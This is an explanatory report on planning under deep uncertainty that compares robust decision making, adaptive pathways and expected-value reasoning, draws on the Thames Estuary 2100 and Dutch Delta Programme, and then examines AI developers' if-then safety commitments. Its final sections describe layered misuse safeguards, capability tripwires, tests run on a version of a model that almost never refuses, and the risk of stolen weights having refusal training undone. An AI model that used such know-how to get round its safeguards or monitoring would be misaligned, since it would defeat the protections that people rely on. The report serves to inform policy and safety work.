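Kwakkel and colleagues applied RDM and DAPP to the same problem, flood protection on the Waas, an invented river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta. They first used RDM to simulate a century without new protection in 5,000 futures. Total flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. Scenario discovery found that 91% of these 972 futures combined severe climate change with urbanisation (coverage), and that damage exceeded €50 billion in 90% of all futures with that combination (density).

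The team then tried higher dikes and wider river channels, and lowered the limit on damage to €10 billion. The remaining failures were harder to describe, and two boxes together covered only 64% of them. Combining measures helped further, but severe climate change and urban growth still led to high casualties and damage in many futures.

They then made the plan adaptive. Their signpost was the number of days on which the river's flow dropped below 1,200 cubic metres a second, averaged over 30 years. They used low water to decide on flood defences because earlier work on the Rhine had found it one of the best indicators of climate change. If the signpost strongly suggested the severe scenario, the simulated planners raised the dikes from a 1-in-500 flood standard to a 1-in-1,000 standard. This reduced costs, damage and casualties further. A 30-year average can work for dikes that last for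 generations, but it would be far too slow for a threat that develops in months.

For the DAPP analysis, a search algorithm assembled measures into pathways and tested them in 200 futures, using 200,000 model runs. It found eleven pathways with different balances of cost and harm. In those that began with higher dikes, the dikes were enough for 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, and several options remained afterwards. Small or medium-sized channel works were enough for only a few years, and were followed by educating residents about evacuation.

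In these pathways, the simulated planners moved to the next measure if an event of a given severity, measured in casualties or economic damage, had occurred in the previous five years. This does no harm in a model, but a real town would have to suffer the flood before it got the better dike. The low-flow signpost from the RDM analysis avoids this problem because it can reach its trigger before any dike fails.

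Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that the two methods are complementary, since planners can use RDM to find where a plan fails and adaptive pathways to plan the responses. The team used a rule from earlier work to decide which weaknesses need a signpost. If an uncertain factor appears in every group of failures, planners should address it with a fixed measure from the start, but if it appears in only one group, they should monitor it and prepare a response. Analysts still have to decide what counts as a failure, which measures to combine and when to stop improving the plan, without direct guidance from RDM, so another team with the same model of the Waas could reasonably have arrived at a different plan.

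## Why not simply act on the best forecast?

Robust decision making and adaptive pathways take a lot of modelling and still leave much to the analysts' judgement. A planner could instead ask good forecasters how probable each future is, calculate each plan's expected value, and choose the plan with the highest. This is the standard rule of decision theory, and its defenders see no reason to drop it under deep uncertainty.

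### The case for expected value

A choice between plans usually implies a judgment about probabilities. If waiting would be ruinous in the event that a dangerous capability arrives early, a developer that waits is acting as if early arrival were improbable. It might as well write down its probability estimate, so that colleagues can challenge it and revise it when new evidence appears.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) discusses a version of this view that John Broome applied to climate policy. Broome concedes that the evidence does not support a single set of probabilities. He still advises policymakers to make their best guess and maximise expected value, or in his words to "do your best with probabilities and values".

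Following this advice means comparing plans by expected value, which takes every possible arrival date into account, not just the most likely one. It can therefore favour an adaptive plan. In the earlier cost table, building safeguards now costs 6 whenever the capability arrives. Building in stages costs 9 if it arrives early, 5 if midway and 2 if late, while waiting costs 20, 12 or 0 for the same dates. If the three dates are equally likely, expected value alone favours the staged plan, which has an expected cost of 5.3, compared with 6 for building now and 10.7 for waiting.

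### What a forecast would have to say

Suppose forecasters agree on a 10% chance of late arrival but not on *p*, the chance of early arrival. The chance of midway arrival is then 0.9 − *p*, and the expected cost of the staged plan is

9*p* + 5(0.9 − *p*) + 2(0.1) = 4.7 + 4*p*

Building now costs 6, so it becomes cheaper once *p* exceeds 1.3/4, or 32.5%. Waiting costs 10.8 + 8*p* and is never the best choice here. Even if early arrival were impossible, waiting would be best only if the forecast put the chance of late arrival above about 78%.

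Forecasters on the same side of the break-even point can again agree on a plan. A forecaster who gives early arrival a 30% chance should choose a different plan from one who gives it 40%, but the wrong choice would raise the expected cost only slightly. At 40%, the staged plan has an expected cost of 6.3, which is 0.3 more than building now.

It is unclear whether anyone can supply a trustworthy *p*. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasts of AGI against the outcome, because AGI has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

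### The case for "good enough in most futures"

Many researchers on deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that meets a set standard across the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad trace its appeal to the worry that the best plan under a planner's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities equally consistent with the evidence.

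In the developer's case, suppose the best guess is a 5% chance of early arrival and a 90% chance of late arrival. The expected loss is 1.6 from waiting and 2.5 from the staged plan. But if the right figures were 30% and 65%, the expected loss would be 6.6 from waiting and about 4.3 from the staged plan. A developer who cannot tell from the evidence which forecast is right might reasonably choose the staged plan, accepting an extra 0.9 in expected loss under the first forecast to avoid the larger loss from waiting under the second.

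Decision theorists have other rules for planners who hold a set of probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad picture the set as a committee in which each member has definite probabilities. One rule permits any plan that at least one member thinks is best, so it may rule out almost no plans. Another ranks each plan by the lowest expected value any member gives it. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting. Members approve every plan they expect to be good enough, and the plan with the most approvals wins.

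They argue that this is better than having each member vote only for a favourite. If 60% of members prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination is split into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like, so a voting rule whose result depends on how they divide it is a poor guide.

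Oddly, satisficing also seems to permit choosing a climate policy that does worse than another in every future, provided both meet the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that planners can treat the standard as a minimum requirement and then discard any plan that another beats in every future. They do not claim to have settled the matter, since some other voting rule might do better still. They also could not appeal to results, because in 2020 the methods were too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

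### Probabilities by the back door

To say that most of the committee approves a plan, someone has to decide how much each member counts. This seems to require probabilities about probabilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage objected that these can be averaged into a single ordinary probability. If three members put early arrival at 10%, 30% and 50%, and each is equally likely to be right, the planner's own probability is the average, 30%, and the planner can use it to calculate expected values.

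One reply is that incomplete evidence justifies only an imprecise opinion, which the whole set of distributions represents, so no single member of the committee is "right". The weights then measure the size of a majority, not the chance that a member is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They add that researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists.

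The reply is weaker still for studies that count futures, as most RDM studies do, because only one future will happen. Ranking plans by the share of sampled futures in which they stay within budget gives the same order as ranking them by expected value, if every sampled future is equally likely and a plan scores 1 for staying within budget and 0 for exceeding it. The choice of sample therefore affects the ranking in the same way as a probability estimate. Helgeson notes a related effect in scenario discovery, where widening the range of an uncertain input makes that input more likely to appear among the conditions for failure.

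A better defence of RDM is that its developers don't intend planners to choose a plan by the count. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and colleagues wrote that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, rather than determining the best strategy. This fits Helgeson's view that the methods mainly help planners structure a decision. A planner could use RDM to find the important futures and invent better plans, then choose among those plans by expected value.

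The way the analysis is set up can still bias the choice of strategy. In a California water study that Helgeson describes, the analysts used the strategy that looked best under the state's demand projections as their base case. Scenario discovery found a "Rapid Growth" scenario that threatened this strategy. The strategy still succeeded in 39% of the simulated futures in that scenario, so the probability of Rapid Growth is not the probability of failure. The analysts had also defined the scenario by one strategy's weaknesses, which may make it a poor basis for judging the others. They can repeat the search for other strategies, but they may then have several descriptions of the problem and no rule for choosing between them.

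Small changes in the objective matter too. Analysts studying four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River looked for operating rules that balanced hydropower, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi. In one version, they judged each rule by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. Helgeson reports that even subtly different formulations of the objective produced significantly different shortlists of rules.

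### Extreme futures and irrelevant options

Minimax regret, which picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, needs no probabilities but can depend heavily on a few futures. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) examines its use in deciding how much electricity capacity the UK should procure. Buying too much is most regrettable if demand is low, and buying too little is most regrettable if the weather is cold. With 19 scenarios, the rule balanced these two extremes at 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 scenarios could change without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. According to the paper, the scenarios that decide the result are often relatively minor.

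Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the developer is offered a crash programme that costs 12, with a government refund of 11 if the capability arrives early. The best available cost for early arrival falls from 6 to 1, which raises the other plans' regret:

| Plan | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards now | 6 | 6 |
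| Wait | 14 | 19 |
| Build in stages on a signpost | 3 | 8 |
| Crash programme | – | 12 |

The developer's choice switches from the staged plan to building now, even though neither plan's costs have changed and the developer rejects the crash programme. Comparing plans by expected value avoids this problem, because adding a third plan does not change the expected costs of the first two.

Mogensen and Thorstad would set an absolute standard, such as a cost limit of 5. The staged plan then succeeds in two of the three futures whether or not the offer exists. RDM's developers have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. But regret is a poor measure of some disasters. If a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented made the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret.

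How well a best guess performs also depends on the measure. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares acting on estimated probabilities as if they were exact with rules that allow for estimation error. Acting on the estimates ranked last among the rules on worst-case performance, second on largest regret, and first on average performance when every possible set of true probabilities counted equally. A planner therefore has to decide what to protect against before asking whether robustness is worth the trade-off.

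### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, is another method for planning under severe uncertainty. The analyst starts from a best estimate and widens the range of possible error around it until a plan no longer meets its requirement. The analyst then prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose a developer's best estimate is that a capability will arrive in 10 years. Plan A stays within budget if it arrives between years 6 and 14, and plan B if it arrives between years 7 and 40. Info-gap ranks A higher because A stays within budget if the estimate is off by up to four years in either direction, compared with three for B. But if any date from year 2 to year 40 is plausible, B stays within budget for 33 years of that range and A for only eight.

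Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap is a simple case of an older worst-case rule, Wald's maximin, and equivalent to a measure called the radius of stability. Sniedovich's *Fooled by local robustness* calls such measures "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possibilities is vast. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) review the use of info-gap in ecology in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, and also object to its sensitivity to the initial estimate. They add that ecologists mostly apply it to uncertain numbers within a model and ignore the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

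Defenders reply that when errors have no known limit, every plan may have an unboundedly bad worst case over the whole range, and that it is useful to know how wrong the best estimate can be. This is reasonable when the estimate is fairly good. But the median survey date for AI moved thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, so a test that allowed four years either way would have been far too narrow. RDM avoids this problem by sampling the full range of each input, but analysts still have to choose where the range ends.

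### An experiment with fishery plans

How analysts present uncertainty may also affect what people decide. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with economic and environmental goals. One group used a computer display built around scenarios, and the other used one built around forecasts.

Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, reports in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) that 18 of the 79 possible strategies had relatively high expected value, and five of those 18 also performed well over a wide range of futures. Both groups found high-value strategies equally often, but the scenario group was more likely to choose one of the robust five, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. The explicit likelihoods,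 which only the forecast group saw, did not seem to help.

The five robust strategies were all among the 18 with high expected value, so participants could choose a robust strategy without giving up much expected value. The experiment does not show what people would do, or should do, when a robust plan is much worse on average. It also gives little support to the claim that scenarios help people restructure decisions by designing additional options. The researchers set out to test this claim, according to Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, but Gong and colleagues found that both groups explored the options in similar ways.

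Scenarios can also mislead. Parker warns that a vivid story may seem more probable than it is, and that each added detail can make the story feel more likely while making it less likely. People may also assume that the scenarios they are given are equally likely.

### Too early or too late

Many people argue that planners should lean towards early dates for dangerous AI capabilities whatever the forecast, because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, but a testing laboratory built ten years too soon may still be useful. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and then the case against it. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that were never attempted. They write that the argument for preparing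 early, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a programme lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the programme is worth up to $10 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the same programme is worth up to $1 trillion. The severity of the harm alone sets no limit on spending, so the case for each further measure depends on how much it reduces the risk.

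The asymmetry does strengthen the case for building now when the harm is severe and the signpost is unreliable, as the developer's table shows. If the cost of waiting when the capability arrives early rises from 20 to 200, waiting becomes much less attractive, but the break-even between building now and the staged plan stays at 32.5%, because neither plan's costs change. But if the signpost also has a 5% chance of missing an early arrival, which would leave the staged developer facing the full 200, the staged plan's expected early-arrival cost rises from 9 to 18.55. Building now then becomes the better choice once early arrival is more than about 10% likely.

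Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful under many timelines, such as technical expertise and the capacity to test models. But for security policy they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, arguing that being caught unprepared would be much worse than building that testing capacity too soon. This use of the asymmetry is more defensible because it applies to a particular measure with a limited downside.

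### What forecasts add to a signpost plan

Planners who rely on signposts still need forecasts, but of a different kind. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific arrival years as weak evidence, and trends in computing power and investment as much stronger evidence. Forecasting research can also help planners choose what to watch, distinguish real gains in capability from flaws in a test, and decide when to revisit assumptions.

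They also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how AI would develop under different policies. A forecast that some event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to an official deciding what to do, unless it also indicates whether a particular action would change that chance.

The most useful forecast for the developer may be how far a model's score on a dangerous-capability test could rise while the next safeguard is being built. Forecasters can check such a prediction within months or a few years and learn from their errors. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive, but the developer needs only the short-range forecast to set a trigger.

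## What happened where signpost-based plans were tried?

Two real programmes have had to get through budgets and disputes with landowners, which the plans for the invented river Waas never faced. Britain's Environment Agency has run the Thames Estuary 2100 plan since 2012, and the Dutch government has a standing group of experts who watch for signs that its national water plan needs to change. Both have kept up their monitoring for years, but neither has yet made the largest decisions its plan was designed for.

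### London's tidal defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984. Upstream, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency shuts the gates when it forecasts a tide that would spill over these defences. Downstream, higher walls have to stop storm tides by themselves. The whole system protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

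The planners asked how much sea-level rise each measure could cope with. On one route, they would raise the smaller defences around the estuary once the sea had risen 20 to 30 centimetres. At 60 to 70 centimetres, they would restore walls upstream and rotate the Barrier's gates past their usual position to block slightly higher tides. At 80 to 90 centimetres, they would rebuild the Barrier to cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. Their first worst case, 4.2 metres by 2100, would need a barrage that closes off the river permanently. Later research lowered the worst case to 2.7 metres, and the central estimate was 90 centimetres. The routes would not diverge until the sea had risen by more than 50 centimetres, so the agency did not have to choose one in 2012.

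Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the limits of the existing defences. The table shows these limits beside the original plan's deadlines and the current ones, which come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. A "1-in-1,000 level" is a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

| Step | Limit of the existing defences | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
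|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's successor | – | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 1-in-1,000 level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2100 | 2090 |

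Closures are limited because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates. These limits are tipping points, and each upgrade deadline is the agency's estimate of when the river will reach one.

Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, Barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. Every ten years it revises the plan. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines for raising the walls move but the required heights stay the same.

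### Why the dates moved

The first full review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found a clear change in sea level. At Southend the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

The other physical indicators were harder to interpret. Over the previous 30 years, 93% of the river flows analysed had increased, but the agency could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation. Barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase. The gates closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, which would have triggered any rule based on a single year, but only two other years had more than ten closures.

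The agency still brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by fifteen years. It had already explained in the review that this was likely because it had switched to a higher projection, 1.15 metres of sea-level rise between 1990 and 2100, and had raised its estimate of the height of today's spring tides, the highest regular tides. A planner who waited for closures to increase would have left the deadline at 2065. The largest change in the plan's first decade therefore came mainly from a new forecast and a corrected measurement.

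The Environment Agency moved some dates in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan because it had allowed too little time for planning and approval. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings the choice of the Thames Barrier's successor forward by ten years, although the successor is still due in 2070. For the downstream walls, the agency now allows 10 to 15 years of planning instead of 5.

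The original plan favoured two options, upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, the options came out much closer together, so it kept all of them open. The drawback is that, until it chooses, the agency needs rights to land for every option in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

### Is the Barrier decision already late?

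The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August 2026 that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than they had anticipated. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. The present one opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that led to it.

Officials think London will need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. If construction takes 30 years, it has to start by 2030 at the latest, and should have started in 2020 if London needs the barrier in 2050. A decision in 2040 would produce a working barrier in 2070 at the earliest, ten to twenty years late by the officials' estimate.

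The same report said the agency expects the barrier to close 50 times a year by 2035. The upstream walls should be raised before closures average 50 a year, but the deadline for raising them is 2050. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, some people inside the agency also doubt that the work is feasible, because it involves so many landowners.

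A newspaper reported these estimates from officials, and they would mean a very steep rise. Rosanes counts a little over 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year. The agency also plans to stop using the Barrier against river floods by 2035, which would reduce the number of closures. It replied publicly that it is "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or a replacement. The published plan still gave 2070 when the story appeared.

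Nobody can yet say whether the agency has missed the right time to start. But the case shows how a plan can become late without any indicator reaching its limit. If the estimated construction time grows from 20 years to 30, work needs to start ten years earlier, and that date may already have passed.

### Antarctic ice and the Dutch plan

In 2016 scientists reported in *Nature* that the Antarctic ice sheet could melt faster than expected, through previously unrecognised processes. This mattered a great deal to the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. But the finding concerned the coming centuries, and tide gauges on the Dutch coast could not confirm it.

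The Delta Programme responded cautiously at first. In *Sea level rising more rapidly* (2016), its officials wrote that they had to take the findings seriously but based their work on properly investigated insights. They wanted the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, to turn the research into a sea-level forecast, which they expected in 2018.

The programme had also appointed a Signal Group of ten experts from research institutes. *Advies Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma 2024* (Petersen, van ’t Klooster and Schasfoort, 2024) describes the group's job as tracking physical, economic, technical and political developments and advising the government's Delta Commissioner every year on how to respond. The group did not wait for the IPCC, and its first activities led to an early warning in 2017 that sea-level rise might accelerate.

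The warning led to a 2018 study of the consequences, which the Dutch institute Deltares carried out for the commissioner. According to De Ingenieur's *Accelerated sea level rise poses a major challenge to the Dutch delta*, Deltares found that maintaining the coastline might take twenty times as much sand as the country now uses. It concluded that the Netherlands needed a "Plan B" within ten years, or by about 2028. The government and its partners then started a research programme on sea-level rise.

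*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) reports that the signals had not yet sped up or changed the plan's implementation. Two of the three authors worked on the programme's monitoring and the third on the commissioner's staff, so they had no obvious reason to understate the monitoring's effect.

Research was a defensible response because studies cost little compared with dikes, and the existing plan already included stronger dikes and extra sand for the near term. But studies do not shorten the time needed to build anything, and the uncertainty remained large. *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise, Potential Consequences, and Adaptive Strategies in The Netherlands* (van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse, 2022) reports that the sea could rise by up to 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 if the world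 warms strongly.

Deltaprogramma (2022) published an external evaluation that was favourable about the Signal Group's work. The evaluators thought the group had asked the right questions. But they found that the national consultative body on the physical environment had not discussed the group's advice, and that there was no procedure for periodically changing the institutes or researchers involved. They told the commissioner and the other parties to start acting on the answers.

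Haasnoot and colleagues write that some of the stakeholders the group was meant to help questioned from the start what it would add, since the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. The early warning partly addresses this doubt, because it came between regular reviews and prompted a study within about a year.

### Telling a trend from a run of bad years

Both programmes had trouble finding a signpost that would change early enough and that people would believe. Haasnoot and colleagues explain that these aims conflict. Signposts close to the cause, such as global sea level, vary less from year to year and tend to show a trend sooner. Flood damage is more likely to persuade a minister, but it shows a trend later because building, storms and luck affect it. On the Thames, sea level had clearly accelerated, but closures of the Barrier, which bear directly on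 its reliability, showed no trend.

Planners can partly overcome this by counting smaller events. The Dutch monitor how often their storm surge barriers close and how often an alarm warns that one may have to close. Alarms are more frequent than closures, so a trend in them should show up sooner. For the same reason, the Dutch use average summer river flow as well as extreme flows, and combine measurements from ten rivers.

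Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, put numbers on this idea for six sites in New Zealand. They supposed that a coastal community would have to change course once a storm tide that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year came five times in ten years. As the sea rises, lower water levels become that frequent first. They therefore set two earlier marks:

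- The signal, which tells the community to begin planning, is five storm tides in ten years at a height that now has an 18% chance of occurring in any year.
- The trigger, which starts the change of course, is five in ten years at a height that now has a 5% chance.

At today's sea level, water has an 18% chance of reaching this height in any given year, or about two years in ten. If the years are independent, the chance of reaching it in five or more years of a given decade is about 2%, so the signal would rarely appear if sea level did not change.

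Timing is the harder problem. Stephens and colleagues had 80% confidence that the signal would come before the community's limit, but only 50% confidence that the trigger would, which is poor odds for a community that may have to relocate. A lower trigger would give more warning, but the researchers conclude that premature action is hard to avoid. They recommend watching social, economic and political signs as well.

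They expected the first signals in ten-year periods starting in 2021. Their dates mark the start of each ten-year count, and the fifth storm tide may not arrive until the end of the decade, which would use up time the community needs for planning. They urged communities to begin planning straight away.

How much warning a place gets depends on its coast. At Zanzibar, where tides account for most of the variation in sea level, rare floods are only slightly higher than common ones, so a small rise in sea level makes them frequent. At Galveston in Texas, storm surges make rare floods much higher than common ones, so the same rise increases their frequency less.

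### Adoption is easier to show than results

Governments have readily adopted these methods. England's 2020 national flood strategy recommends adaptive pathways to every authority that manages flood risk. *National guidance for adapting to coastal hazards and sea-level rise* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes New Zealand's guidance on coastal hazards, which shows councils how to plan changes of pathway. These documents are evidence that officials find the approach useful or persuasive, but not that it has prevented a flood or saved money.

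Evidence of results is scarce for good reasons. The first major deadline on the Thames is in 2040, so London has not yet tested the plan's main promise, which is to have the right defence ready when the city needs it. A fair test would also require an estimate of what a conventional plan would have done, whereas the Thames reviews record water levels, closures and the state of the walls. Researchers were also slow to develop standards for monitoring. According to *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, earlier work had no criteria for judging in advance whether a signpost would be effective.

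The record does support the narrower claim that the Environment Agency kept checking its assumptions for more than a decade and, when the evidence changed, revised its deadlines decades before they fell due. The agency added a summary of the fifteen-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) web page in August 2026. A fixed plan with a serious review every ten years might have done the same, so the reviews may deserve more credit than the pathways.

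### What these programmes had that AI planners lack

Sea level is easier to monitor than AI capabilities. It rises by millimetres a year, and the gauge at Southend has a record of more than a century. Developers can also measure AI capabilities repeatedly, but the tests have short histories and capabilities can increase suddenly.

The Thames also has a public body in charge, the Environment Agency, but its authority is limited. It maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. In much of London, an 1879 act lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences. Funding is also uncertain. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012, and Rosanes reports that nobody has settled how to pay for a £20 billion barrier.

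An AI developer is better placed in one respect, since it can order and pay for safeguards on its own models without negotiating with thousands of landowners. But it cannot make its competitors do the same. A competitor's unprotected model could cause the harm that the developer's safeguards were meant to prevent, just as a weak wall elsewhere on the river can flood a neighbour whose own wall is sound.

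The biggest difference is the time available. Dutch officials could wait two years for an IPCC forecast, and the Environment Agency still had decades to correct its mistake when it discovered that it had allowed ten years too few for planning. An AI developer may have only months between the first warning and a dangerous capability. Unlike flood planners, it can gain time by holding back its own model, but misjudging by even one year how long a safeguard takes to build could use up all the warning it gets.

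## Are AI companies' if-then commitments adaptive pathways?

The Thames plan ties each upgrade to a limit of the existing defences. AI companies' safety frameworks also have a signpost, a threshold and a required response, but most cover only one step. They rarely set out a choice of later measures or estimate how long each measure will be enough.

### The tripwire and the safeguard

These policies rest on if-then commitments, statements made in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He has since changed his view, but the primer is still a clear account of the reasoning behind the policies.

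In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire capability" is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot yet meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

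Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to appeal to people who disagree about dates. Those who think the capability is close would expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come would expect the company to pay for little more than testing. A company still needs forecasts, and Karnofsky suggests that it predict when its models will reach the tripwire and schedule its hiring and work on safeguards accordingly.

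*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to build, because a developer can install quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a tripwire.

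It is difficult to test whether a model has crossed a tripwire. The ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that would be too dangerous. Testers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 used far easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails an easy test almost certainly cannot guide an amateur through the whole process, but one that passes might not be able to either. So as models improve, developers lose their evidence of safety before they have clear evidence of danger.

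Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, the developer should assume that the dangerous capability may well be present.

### When Anthropic could not rule out the danger

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the first time it had activated them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections for models above certain thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over this threshold, but the model's knowledge of such weapons had improved so much that the company could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

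Anthropic's plans for the ASL-3 safeguards date from October 2024, seven months before it activated them, according to its public list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on access, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for threats in more depth, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the other three. To protect the model weights, it planned to replace employees' standing access with temporary access that required a stated reason and approval.

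On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the requirement easier to meet just before it took effect. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have failed the old standard or had never meant it to cover these insiders.

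Nobody knows how early the activation came, either. Opus 4 may have been far from able to help someone make a weapon, or very close. The first version of the policy had called for a sixfold margin in scale between the point where tests gave a warning and the point of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques.

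The same difficulty later arose with another threshold, for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

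OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold. This second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. The table gives the thresholds in shortened form.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle without human intervention |
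| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

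A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, except in the self-improvement category, which specifically requires security controls. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI runs automated tests before it deploys any model that might cross a new threshold. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. To measure what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a closer study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group also recommends whether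 the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

The self-improvement category comes closest to a flood planner's early trigger. OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on large investments in safety and security by the time a model reaches High, because it will need them at Critical. Its leading indicator of the Critical level is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and its lagging indicator is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

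For the other categories, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but the framework sets no score or date that would trigger this work.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

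### Google DeepMind's early warnings

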